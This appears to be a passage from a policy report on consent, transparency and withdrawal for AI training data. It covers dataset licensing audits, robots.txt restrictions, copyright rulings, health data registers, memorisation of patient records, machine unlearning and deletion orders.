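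xAI appealed, and told the Ninth Circuit that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech at Columbia University, supported transparency in a brief on 22 July, according to Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a campaign group's guide to the case, expected the appeal court to rule later in the year. Its ruling could affect other disclosure laws, because the judges have to decide how strictly to test rules that compel a company to speak.

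xAI's trade-secret argument would be stronger against a law that required a complete list of datasets. xAI has published European summaries for some of its Grok models, which suggests that it can describe its data in general terms without giving away much.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares these data transparency laws to nutrition labels on food and argues that their drafters have taken too little account of research on which disclosures work. A shopper who reads a nutrition label can decide not to buy the food, but someone whose post is already in a training set has no equivalent choice. A disclosure therefore helps that person only if it is specific enough to support a complaint or a claim.

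### Missing and wrong licences

A developer cannot disclose terms that it never recorded. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and lawyers, studied this problem in *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). They traced more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning, from 44 collections, back to their creators. They recorded each dataset's sources, creators and licence, and compared the licence with what popular hosting sites displayed.

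The hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and over half of the licences they did give were wrong. The errors often made a dataset appear less restricted than its creator intended. Tracing the datasets back through papers and web pages cut the share with no known licence to about 30%.

Datasets lose their licence terms as people combine and re-release them. One researcher releases a set of medical questions for non-commercial use, another adds it to a collection of a hundred datasets, and a third uploads the collection under a single permissive licence. A company that downloads the third version may believe it has permission to use the questions commercially. Genetic archives avoid some of this confusion by attaching use codes to each dataset.

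The audit describes datasets from 2023 and earlier, and hosting sites may have improved since. It also traced only the licence each dataset's creator had chosen. Someone who scrapes a patient forum and releases the posts under an open licence may have no right to do so, and the patients who wrote the posts have no part in the choice.

### Robots.txt and the spread of restrictions

Websites can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a text file at a standard address on the site. A crawler is supposed to read it before it copies anything else. Two lines are enough to turn away OpenAI's crawler:

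```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler and the second tells it to avoid every page. The convention dates from 1994, when site owners mainly wanted to protect their servers from overload. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, made it a formal standard in 2022. The standard states that the rules do not control access, so a crawler that ignores them can still copy the pages.

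*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, measured how quickly websites adopted such restrictions. It covered about 14,000 web domains from three large training datasets, including C4, a cleaned copy of part of Common Crawl. The sample combined the domains that contributed the most text with 10,000 chosen at random. The study used archived copies of robots.txt files and terms of service to track changes from 2016 to April 2024.

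Restrictions rose sharply in the last year of that period. By its end, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of all the text in C4 and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of all the text in C4. Many sites therefore had rules for human readers that their robots.txt files did not express to crawlers.

Those figures are more than two years old. A later study of news sites, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025), found that the share of reputable sites turning away at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only 9% of misinformation sites did. News publishers have more reason than most to object, so the rate for the whole web is probably lower.

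In July 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers the pages of about a fifth of all websites, made blocking AI crawlers the default for new customers. Unlike robots.txt, Cloudflare's block can stop a crawler that does not cooperate. But the default makes refusals harder to interpret, because a site may be closed to crawlers only because its owner never changed a setting. Dynamic consent has the same problem when participants do not respond.

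### Preferences about purpose

A robots.txt file sets rules for crawlers by name, but site owners usually care about how their pages are used. An owner who wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to know what each company's crawlers are for and update the file whenever a new crawler appears. Sometimes owners can't choose separately for each use. The European Commission is investigating whether Google broke competition law by using publishers' pages in its AI search features without letting them opt out, according to Fortune's *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems* (2025).

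The IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in early 2025 to let site owners state which uses of their content they allow, instead of naming individual crawlers. Under its drafts, a site could add a line to robots.txt, or a label to each page it sends, that refuses foundation model training but allows search. The signal would apply to every crawler, including ones the owner doesn't know about. The group missed its original deadline of August 2025, partly because members disagreed about how to define the categories of use, and it was still revising the drafts in early 2026.

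Even a finished standard would only state a preference, and that preference would have to carry over to copies of the page. A site may block GPTBot but allow Common Crawl's crawler, whose copies OpenAI also uses. OpenAI reports that it checks for GPTBot instructions for the sites in public datasets and applies them where available. Anthropic describes only what its own crawler does, although the European form also has a field for third-party datasets. A signal added today does not affect copies made earlier, such as those from 2013.

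### Whose permission a website can give

All these signals come from whoever runs the website. On the patient forum, that is a company or volunteer who may never have discussed AI with the members. If the operator lets crawlers in, the woman with diabetes can exclude her post only by deleting it before a crawler arrives. If the operator licenses the forum's posts to a developer, the operator may be paid for what she wrote.

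She may also have written about other people, such as a sister who stopped taking the same medicine after a miscarriage. The forum can refuse the crawler, and the woman can delete the post, but the sister may not know the post exists. The same is true of a patient in a newspaper story or a child in a parent's blog. A health register starts from records about identified patients, so a custodian can usually apply an opt-out by looking up the patient's number, but web pages have no such number for the people they describe.

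A signal for websites is useful for letting publishers control their material, but it should not count as consent from the people whose information appears on the page. An AI developer's register would need separate entries for the website's terms and for whatever basis the developer has for using personal information.

### Asking a developer's own users

A developer can ask its account holders directly for permission to train AI on their data. In July 2026, Samsung began asking users of Samsung Health, an app that records data such as exercise and sleep, to let it use their health data to train AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Your Health Data Could Help Train AI* (2026). The request drew privacy complaints.

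Asking users is better than saying nothing, and in Europe Samsung would have little choice, because using health data requires a special justification such as explicit consent. But "AI training" describes a technique rather than a purpose. Samsung could use the same sleep records to train a model that detects breathing problems, a general assistant or a product for insurers. A user who agreed to "AI training" without further detail would have given something closer to blanket consent than to broad consent. To make an informed choice, she would need to know which kinds of model Samsung plans to train, whether other companies will get those models, and whether she would lose any features by refusing.

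Samsung also has an advantage over a company that crawls the web, because it can contact its users again. It could ask them a new question whenever the purpose changes, or regularly send them a digest of the models trained on their data.

Chatbot companies tend to rely on opt-outs. Until September 2025, Anthropic used conversations for training only if a user had switched the setting on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic then reversed the rule, so that it may use conversations unless the user switches the setting off. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 refers to users who choose to allow the use of their data, which presumably includes those who left the setting on.

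OpenAI answers "No" to whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with the model, but "Yes" to whether it used interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT. The "No" may be literally correct, since the public could not use GPT-6 Astra before its release, but a ChatGPT user who read only that answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained the model on ChatGPT conversations. Kieran Maynard's blog post *EU AI Act training transparency* compares the forms and finds that answers on user data vary more between companies than most other answers do.

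### Legitimate interests in Europe

Developers do not claim to have consent for most web data. In Europe they usually rely on legitimate interests, a legal basis in the GDPR with three tests: the developer must have a lawful interest, such as building a useful product; it must need the personal data to pursue that interest; and people's interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's, which depends partly on whether they could reasonably have expected the use. The EDPB accepted in a December 2024 opinion that AI developers can in principle pass these tests, but left each case to national regulators.

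In the best-known court decision, on 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. It ruled in urgent proceedings, which examine a case less thoroughly than a full trial. The decision also concerned a company that could notify its own users, so it would be harder to apply to the patient forum, where the woman has no relationship with the developer and probably received no notice.

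The GDPR allows the use of sensitive data, including health information, that people have clearly made public themselves. That might cover what the woman wrote about her own diabetes but not what she wrote about her sister, and a crawler cannot easily distinguish the two.

### Copyright and fair use

Copyright law separately determines whether a developer needs permission from the owner of a text or picture. In the European Union, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved that right in a suitable way. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. This gives signals such as robots.txt some legal weight in Europe, which is why the European form has a field for them.

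American developers rely mostly on fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. Federal trial judges reached different results in 2025:

| Case | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, February | Not fair use | Ross used legal summaries to build a competing search tool, which was not generative AI |
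| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | The model transformed the books into something new |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June | Fair use in this case | The authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market |

Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle the claims about pirated copies. The judge had also approved of Anthropic buying and scanning printed books, which fits the "acquired physical texts" in its European summary. In the Meta case, the judge warned that training without permission would often be unlawful if authors could show that AI-written books were displacing theirs.

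The Anthropic ruling is relevant to a register because it shows that how a developer acquired its data can matter as much as how it used them. Neither the European form nor AB 2013 has a field that would have exposed the pirated library. A developer could describe such a source simply as books, without explaining how it acquired them.

European judges have also disagreed about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image model were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics that they had memorised and could reproduce. Both were first-instance judgments, about different models and different laws. If more courts take the Munich view, developers may need permission to keep and share the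 weights as well as a licence to train.

These copyright cases do not protect the people described in a text. A patient described in a case report has no copyright claim because they did not write it. A hospital that owns the copyright can license the report for training, but if the patient is identifiable, it also needs a legal basis under data protection law.

### Compared with a health data-use register

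Health registers and AI training-data summaries share only a few fields. The left-hand column combines the British standard's minimum fields with the most useful additional fields from the NHS register.

| Health register | European AI summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation using the data | Provider of the model | Developer |
| Purpose in plain language | None | How the data serve the system's purpose |
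| Expected public benefit | None | None |
| Date of approval | None, only the date the model went on the market | None, only when the data were first used |
| Names of datasets | Large public ones, and private ones already known | Sources or owners, in summary |
| Legal basis | None, though there is a field for licences | None, though it covers copyright and licences |
| Whether opt-outs applied | General description of copyright opt-outs | None |
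| Copy or secure environment | None | None |
| Permission to pass data on | None | None |
| Links to findings | None | None |

The AI forms also cover topics that health registers do not, such as crawler behaviour, the use of synthetic data and the removal of illegal material. These matter when a developer gathers its own data from millions of places, but not when a hospital researcher receives three named datasets from NHS England.

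The largest difference is that an entry in a health register covers one agreement, while an AI summary covers one model, and sometimes several, without describing how anyone uses them. OpenAI applies its summary to GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so it may cover versions that did not exist when the company wrote it. NHS England's single entry for 71 Covid projects had a similar weakness.

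No official body collects the European summaries in one place either. Each provider publishes its own, according to Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act*, a privately built dataset of the summaries. Anyone who wants to know which models used a particular archive would have to search dozens of documents, most of which would not name it.

The approval row has no AI counterpart because no outside body approves the training. The developer decides whether to use the data and publishes its summary once the model is ready for sale. Anthropic dated its summary the day Claude Opus 5 entered the European market, and OpenAI dated its summary the day before GPT-6 Astra entered it. By then an objection could affect only later training, unless a regulator or court ordered the developer to delete the model.

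## Withdrawing consent after a model has been trained

People who give data to medical research can normally withdraw at any time. UK Biobank offers three levels of withdrawal. Under "no further contact", it stops contacting participants but keeps using their samples and collecting their health records. Under "no further access", it also stops collecting new records, but researchers can still use what it already holds. Under "no further use", it destroys their samples and data.

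When a participant withdraws from UK Biobank, researchers have to remove her data from their own work. *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* describes a rule that took effect on 1 April 2026. The operator of UK Biobank's cloud platform gives each project at least two weeks' notice, then blocks access to files that include the participant until the researchers accept an update. The instructions cover files and databases but do not mention models trained on them.

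### Finished research and future use

When a participant withdraws, most studies stop future use of their data but leave finished research unchanged. In the Generation Study, which tests newborns' DNA, a family can withdraw after the baby's data have entered the research library. Research already using the data continues, but no new research on them begins, according to the NHS Genomics Education Programme's *The Generation Study*. If someone withdraws fully from Our Future Health, a British cohort study, it destroys their data and samples, apart from what it must keep for purposes such as auditing. It cannot remove them from research already done, according to Our Future Health's *How can I leave the programme?*

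As with the European opt-out, one reason is to keep results reliable. British data protection law also gives research data special protection from deletion requests, according to *What will happen if I stop taking part in the trial*, a guide from the clinical trials unit Leeds CTRU. Data sharing also puts a practical limit on withdrawal. In *The evolution of withdrawal*, Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014) examined how the right to withdraw changes once biobanks share samples and data across networks.

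A participant's stored record is easy to delete because it has its own row in a table. A published average is finished research, because nobody needs her record to read it and it reveals almost nothing about her. A trained model fits neither case. It has no row to delete, but her record helped set the weights it uses for every prediction. A hospital could run the model on new patients for years after she withdrew, and the model might be able to reproduce parts of her record.

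A person who withdraws consent may fear that the model will reveal information about her, in which case it matters how much of her data it has memorised. Or she may not want to contribute to the product at all, as the Havasupai donors did not want to contribute to research on migration. Proof that the model has memorised none of her data would address only the first concern.

### What models remember about patients

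Recent tests of models trained on coded records, the kind of data used for Foresight, have found little memorisation. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the hospital records of 228,508 patients. They gave it part of a record and measured how well it predicted the next 100 codes. Even when given 320 to 400 codes, it did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on patients in the training data than on other patients.

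Accurate predictions do not prove memorisation, because illnesses follow patterns. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells, as a doctor might. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from little more than a history of falls and a short emergency visit. The model may have memorised that diagnosis, but falls can also be a sign of drinking. Given only demographic details, the model made predictions of sensitive diagnoses that were not much better than guesses.

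Stibbe and colleagues got around this problem by adding the letter A or B, chosen at random, to the end of each record and training a second model. Nothing in a patient's medical history predicts the letter, so the model can beat chance only by memorising something about that patient. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.5 for others. A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1. The test can therefore detect strong memorisation, and the full-sized model showed very little. The researchers caution that other ways of querying the model might reveal more.

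Models trained on doctors' written notes can retain far more. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained an open language model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 American patients, with the names left in. They then prompted it with the kind of details an appointment reminder contains: the patient's name and date of birth, the doctor, the practice and the date of the last visit. The model reproduced passages from that patient's notes in 95.9% of its outputs. Its outputs also often revealed which patients had had an abortion (0.91 on the same scale) or had HIV (0.82). The model did much worse on similar patients outside the training data.

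This was close to a worst case. Every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model had not been trained to refuse requests, as chatbots are. About 36% of the memorised text was standard template wording. When given only public details such as age and occupation, the model did no better than guessing. The result still shows that a language model can reveal a patient's history to someone who knows a few ordinary facts about her.

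In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) also found that models fine-tuned on 10,000 inpatient records from a Connecticut health system reproduced 3,192 pieces of legally protected information. In other tests, up to 87% of what models had memorised during earlier medical training survived later fine-tuning, so a developer can't count on new training to erase an old record.

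Near-copies make removal harder still, because doctors often paste text from one note into the next and edit it slightly. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) reports that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that the usual software for removing duplicates misses near-copies. A hospital that deletes a patient's main record but overlooks an edited passage in another file may leave much of the memorisation risk in place.

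### Retraining all or part of a model

The surest way to honour a withdrawal is to delete the record and retrain the model from the start. For large models, this can take days or weeks on specialised computers, according to *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026). Machine unlearning means any method that makes a trained model behave as if it had never learned from certain data.

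Suppose a hospital takes four days to train a model on data from 200,000 patients, the time Stibbe and colleagues allowed for a dataset of similar size. If one patient withdrew each week and the hospital retrained the model each time, retraining would occupy its computers for more than half of every week.

The hospital could instead divide the patients at random into 20 groups of 10,000 and train a separate model on each group. If training time is proportional to the number of patients, each model takes 4.8 hours to train. Software averages the answers of all 20 models to make a prediction. When a patient withdraws, the hospital deletes her record and retrains only her group's model, because the other 19 were not trained on her data.

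The hospital can save more time by dividing each group into ten batches, training on them in order and saving a copy of the weights after each. If the patient's record is in the seventh batch, the hospital goes back to the weights saved after the sixth and repeats training on the last four batches. On average, it repeats 55% of the group's training, which takes about 2.6 hours.

The advantage shrinks when the hospital handles many withdrawals together, because those patients are spread across the groups. If *n* patients withdraw, the expected number of groups to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). The table leaves out the extra saving from batches.

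| Withdrawals handled together | Groups to retrain | Time in parts | Time to retrain everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.8 hours | 96 hours |
| 20 | About 13 | 62 hours | 96 hours |
| 100 | Nearly all 20 | 95 hours | 96 hours |

Training in parts can also make the model worse. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, the hospital has about 20 patients with it but only about one in each group, too few for any of the 20 models to learn from. Smaller groups might also increase memorisation, as in the model trained on 1,000 patients, although that model was deliberately overtrained. The hospital has to choose this design before training because it cannot divide a finished model. If it builds on a company's foundation model, it can remove only what its own records added.

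Porter and colleagues also suggest keeping patients' data out of the weights where possible. Software can store the records separately and supply the relevant ones when the model is used. Withdrawal then mostly means deleting a file, though extracts may remain in logs. This would work for an assistant that summarises a patient's own notes, but not for a model like Foresight, which has to learn patterns from millions of histories.

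### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes the weights of a finished model directly, often in hours. The simplest method runs training in reverse, shifting each weight in the direction that raises the error on the withdrawn record:

new weight = old weight + (step size × slope of the error on the withdrawn record)

Many methods add a second term that keeps the model accurate on the remaining records.

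A model can still contain information that it no longer gives out. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained language models to memorise details of 400 invented people, then used five methods to make them forget some of those details. After one method, a model asked for a forgotten postcode produced nonsense, but the researchers recovered about 97% of the forgotten postcodes, scored character by character, by examining the probabilities inside the model. The same examination of a model trained without those details recovered nothing beyond chance.

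The postcode test covered only five people, and the models had memorised everything perfectly beforehand, which real models rarely do. Recovery also required access to the model's internals, so a hospital that keeps its weights private is safer from it than a developer that publishes them. One of the five methods resisted recovery better than the others but still left traces.

Ordinary users may also sometimes recover information. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that a model can pass the standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when a user rephrases the question or sets up a role-play. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that a withdrawal has worked.

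Unlearning can also affect patients who have not withdrawn consent. In *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records*, Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026) removed 1%, 5% and 10% of the training records from models that screen for Covid or predict death and shock in hospital. Existing unlearning methods made the models' performance less equal between ethnic groups and between hospitals. Their own method reduced this inequality.

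The 158 participants who left UK Biobank over the April 2026 listings were about 0.03% of its volunteers, but withdrawals may be concentrated in one group. Porter and colleagues give the example of an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander community that withdraws approval for the use of its data in a model of diabetes risk. Removing the data could make the model less accurate for that community.

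Certified unlearning methods mathematically guarantee that the altered model is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one, but they work mainly for simpler models. Porter and colleagues conclude that approximate unlearning may not be enough when a patient withdraws consent, and that the organisation may have to use a certified method, retrain the model or retire it. That seems right if the organisation promised to remove the patient's data, because it can't reliably show that approximate unlearning has done so.

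### Custodians' rules on trained models

A custodian that can't remove a record from a model can still control how the model is shared. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* allows researchers to keep the models they train on participants' data, but they must return the learned parameters, which UK Biobank can make available to other researchers. They may also share a trained model with outsiders, unless it could reproduce participants' data, generate equivalent real or synthetic data, or otherwise substitute for the original data. They may not put participants' data into a public generative model.

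A program that gives only a person's risk of heart disease would probably pass this test, but a model like Foresight probably would not, because it is designed to generate patients' histories. UK Biobank leaves the judgement to the researcher, who may want to publish the model, and does not specify how to test it. The policy also does not cover withdrawal. A participant may choose "no further use" after her data have helped set the parameters of a model that UK Biobank continues to supply to others.

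The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) is much stricter. It runs a secure data environment for data from long-running British population studies and does not let any model leave. In December 2025, UK LLC explained that a model's weights might contain information about participants. Researchers could still bring in models trained elsewhere then, but by May 2026 UK LLC had banned that too.

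UK LLC also requires all work on a model to stay within the approved project, because generative models can predict many medical outcomes that the project was not set up to study. If a team has approval to study asthma, it can't use its model to predict depression unless UK LLC approves the new research question. Adding AI to an existing project requires ethics approval and ultimately a new application. In its December policy, UK LLC said it regularly audited projects and outputs to enforce this limit on scope. A similar limit would have made clear that Foresight's Covid restriction also covered later uses of the model.

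The ban on exports prevents researchers from testing a model on patients elsewhere or using it in a clinic, so the model may never benefit anyone outside the research project. But because every copy stays in one place, UK LLC could have a model retrained or deleted if participants withdrew. Under NIH's less restrictive rules on generative models, approved collaborators may share a model but must delete it when the project closes.

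### Orders to delete models

Regulators sometimes make a company delete a whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did so in 2019, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). It ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete any algorithms that came wholly or partly from data the firm had illegally collected from Facebook users.

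The next case concerned Everalbum, the maker of a photo app. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without asking and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. According to Mintz, the company had 90 days to delete the models.

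In 2022 the FTC announced a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The companies had allegedly collected data from children as young as eight through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission. They had to delete the data collected illegally from children under 13, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. Lawyers call orders to destroy algorithms "algorithmic disgorgement". *Beyond algorithmic disgorgement*, a legal paper, describes how other regulators and litigants have since begun to seek such orders.

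The FTC may now be using the remedy less. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition. The settlement required no payment or deletion of data, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Some Democrats complained that the settlement was too weak, as Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, told the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the three million photos, which it had received 12 years earlier, and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

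These cases show that a company can delete a whole model, at least a specialised one. But the FTC was responding to alleged deception or illegal collection, so its orders do not help a patient who validly agreed and later changed her mind. An order also would not remove copies of weights that the company had already published.

European law gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased, but according to Porter and colleagues, no court has settled whether this right covers a model's weights. The EDPB says in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators must assess case by case whether an AI model still involves the processing of personal data. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, deleting the dataset may therefore not be enough, but patients cannot assume that the model must be deleted too. The evidence on memorisation would probably matter in such a case. It would be hard to argue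 that the model Ronaghi and colleagues tested is anonymous, but easier for the one Stibbe and colleagues trained.

### What an organisation can promise

*Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping* (O'Dea, Naz and colleagues, 2026) proposes plain terms for a mental health databank that would collect data from phones and wearable devices. Participants could withdraw their data from new model training, but models already trained on it would remain. Some participants would want more, but they would know about this limit before they joined.

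An organisation can sometimes promise more, depending on how far the model has got.

| Stage | What it can promise | What it cannot promise |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | To delete the record, so that none of its future models learns from it | That nobody else has a copy |
| During training | To restart from weights saved before the model used the record | That leaving the record out from now on undoes its earlier effect |
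| Trained but not released | To retrain or delete the model by a stated date | That approximate unlearning has removed everything |
| Offered as a service | To replace the model for all users with one trained without the record | That it can take back answers already given |
| Weights published | To leave the record out of later versions | That other people will delete their copies |
| Successor model | To train from random weights without the record | That a successor built from the old weights, or from text the old model wrote, is free of its influence |

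The organisation must know which records went into which model to keep any of these promises. O'Dea and colleagues recommend that researchers document the training datasets, dates and consent status for every version.

A regular replacement date would make the promise much cheaper to keep. If the hospital in the example retrained its model every January anyway, leaving out everyone who had withdrawn during the year would add almost no cost. It could then tell patients: "We will stop using your record for new training within 30 days. Models that have already learned from it will stay in use until January." A patient who withdrew in February would wait eleven months, but she would know when the hospital would stop using a model trained on her record.

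## Why consent given once rarely covers later uses of a model

A hospital that retrains its model every January can tell patients how long it will use a model trained on their records, but it may not know what it will use the model for. If patients agreed to research on kidney disease and the hospital later adapts the model to predict depression, the right to withdraw helps only those who hear about the change. For the others, the only protection is whatever limits their original consent placed on later uses.

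Critics give four reasons why consent given once rarely covers later uses of a model. A general model has no fixed list of purposes, its weights pass to people the data donor never dealt with, new methods allow new inferences from old data, and a model reveals things about people who never consented. Health researchers have faced all of these problems before, though some are worse with models.

### Purposes that nobody listed

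*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes what it calls the scope problem. Many people don't know that a developer has used their data, so they have had no chance to agree, and those who do know cannot foresee what the model will produce. In one example, a voice actor lets a company use her recordings for audiobooks. A model trained on them could also imitate her endorsing a politician, giving financial advice or delivering hate speech.

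Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that informed consent becomes impossible. That goes too far, because the actor does not have to foresee a use in order to exclude it. Permission for audiobooks leaves out everything that is not an audiobook. *Consent verification monitoring* (2022) puts this as a formal rule, under which an existing consent serves for a new purpose only if the old purpose includes the new one:

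new purpose ⊆ purpose agreed to

An actor's consent to a voice model for audiobook narration does not cover using the model to endorse a politician. The actor's main difficulty is making the company, and anyone else who gets the model, use it only for narration. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has signed agreements with two AI voice companies that give actors some say over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin think it is unclear how much these agreements protect actors.

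A general model almost always breaks the rule. Its developer wants people to use it for anything lawful, and one allowed use outside the agreed purpose is enough to break it. Consent to diabetes research cannot cover a model that also writes advertisements. The EDPB considers consent to "scientific research" too vague and also rules out storing personal data for a purpose that general.

UK Biobank's volunteers did not get a list of studies either, but a researcher with a new purpose has to apply for the data again, and somebody then checks that purpose against the consent form. A person can ask a chatbot a new kind of question without anyone's approval, which is the clearest difference in kind between sharing a dataset and sharing a model.

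If European law treated training as scientific research, developers would not have to test whether the old and new purposes are compatible. In a comment on the EDPB's draft guidelines, Manab (2026) criticizes the board for not saying whether training a foundation model counts as scientific research. The draft's only AI example is about evaluating a model.

*Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) reports online posts in which people question whether data collected for treatment should later train AI. One poster predicted that companies would soon transcribe every conversation between patients and doctors "for a wide range of uses". People who post about AI are not typical patients, so these posts don't show how common the objection is.

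### Weights in other people's hands

Donors' material has always moved between institutions, as the Havasupai samples and the data downloaded from UK Biobank did. But UK Biobank had a contract with each institution that received data, whereas a model can pass through several companies that have no agreement with the people whose data trained it. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a social media platform that gets its users' consent and sells their data to an AI developer, which then licenses its model to a company that makes tools for creating content. That last company cannot contact the users because it doesn't know who they are.

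The law divides responsibility along the same lines. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, covers developers that train on a dataset someone else has already scraped. The developer and the scraper are each in principle responsible only for their own processing, so the scraper is not responsible for the reuse. If the scraper was following the developer's instructions, the developer is generally responsible for the scraping too. Someone who objects must therefore first find out who scraped the data, who trained on it, and whether the scraper was following the developer's instructions.

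How serious this is depends on how an organisation shares its model. NIH lets researchers share generative models trained on its controlled genomic data only with other approved users, so the donors' terms still apply when the weights are shared. A company that runs its model as a service can at least cut off a customer. Once a company publishes the weights, nobody can compare each new use with the original consent.

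### New inferences from old genomes

A stored genome stays the same while researchers learn to read more from it. Suppose a woman gives blood to a Hungarian biobank in 2026. The laboratory sequences her genome, but nobody knows whether one of her genetic variants matters. In 2031 a retrained model classifies the variant as a cause of heart disease, without a new sample or further sequencing. Mónika Nogel calls this the "sample–data–inference gap" in *Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI*.

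Hungary's 2025 law allows broad consent to current and future medical research of "national strategic significance". Researchers must tell participants beforehand that they will receive no results, and a decree forbids anyone to re-identify coded samples for the benefit of a participant or close relative. Under these rules, the woman could not learn about her variant through the research, even if doctors could treat the condition.

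Nogel accepts that uncertain findings call for caution, but she wants a way to report those that are serious, independently confirmed and medically useful. She cites a large German study in which patients who understood broad consent better were more willing to take part and more opposed to a strict rule against reporting findings. A signature therefore doesn't show that someone accepts every condition on the form.

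Geneticists were reclassifying variants long before current AI models, so this problem is not new. AI produces more new findings, and faster. Nogel does not think every re-analysis needs new consent, since requiring it each time would be burdensome and would leave some people out.

Data from one part of a person's life can also be used to infer facts about another. Pistilli and Trevelin retell the story of Target, an American retailer that identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A father reportedly learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy after the company sent her advertisements for baby products. A customer who lets a shop analyse her purchases has not obviously agreed to let it infer that she is pregnant.

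*EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), a notice from Iceland's Data Protection Authority, reports that under EDPB guidelines from July 2026, data may still be personal if somebody can use them to infer information about an individual. A dataset that was anonymous when a hospital released it might therefore legally become personal data as inference methods improve, even if nobody alters it.

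### Relatives and strangers

Suppose one person in 400 carries a genetic variant that greatly raises the risk of cancer. If a woman joins a study and turns out to carry it, her sister's chance of carrying it rises from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 2, even though the sister never consented. Photographs raise a similar problem, because someone who uploads a picture of a party also uploads images of the guests. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) discusses both as cases that individual consent cannot handle. For DNA, it suggests that a family might decide together, but that could let a brother stop his sister from joining a cancer study.

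The EDPB warns that a model may infer more about a person by combining training data about her with data about other people. The sister mentioned in the forum post about diabetes medicine has data protection rights of her own because the training data describe her, and the woman who wrote the post could not consent for her.

A man who has refused to join any study is in a different position from participants, because a model trained on volunteers learned nothing from his records. It can still estimate his risk of depression from his age, prescriptions and sleep. Medicine has long made this kind of estimate. Smokers, for example, know their risk of lung cancer from studies of other people. Medical research would stop if everyone who resembled a participant could veto it.

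Anyone with the model can now more easily make such a prediction about a named person. Rules on what people may do with predictions, such as the European ban on using health data to deny people insurance, would protect that person better than rules on consent to training. A small community such as the Havasupai has a stronger claim to be asked for consent, because researchers can identify the group and approach it.

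### Consent to oversight

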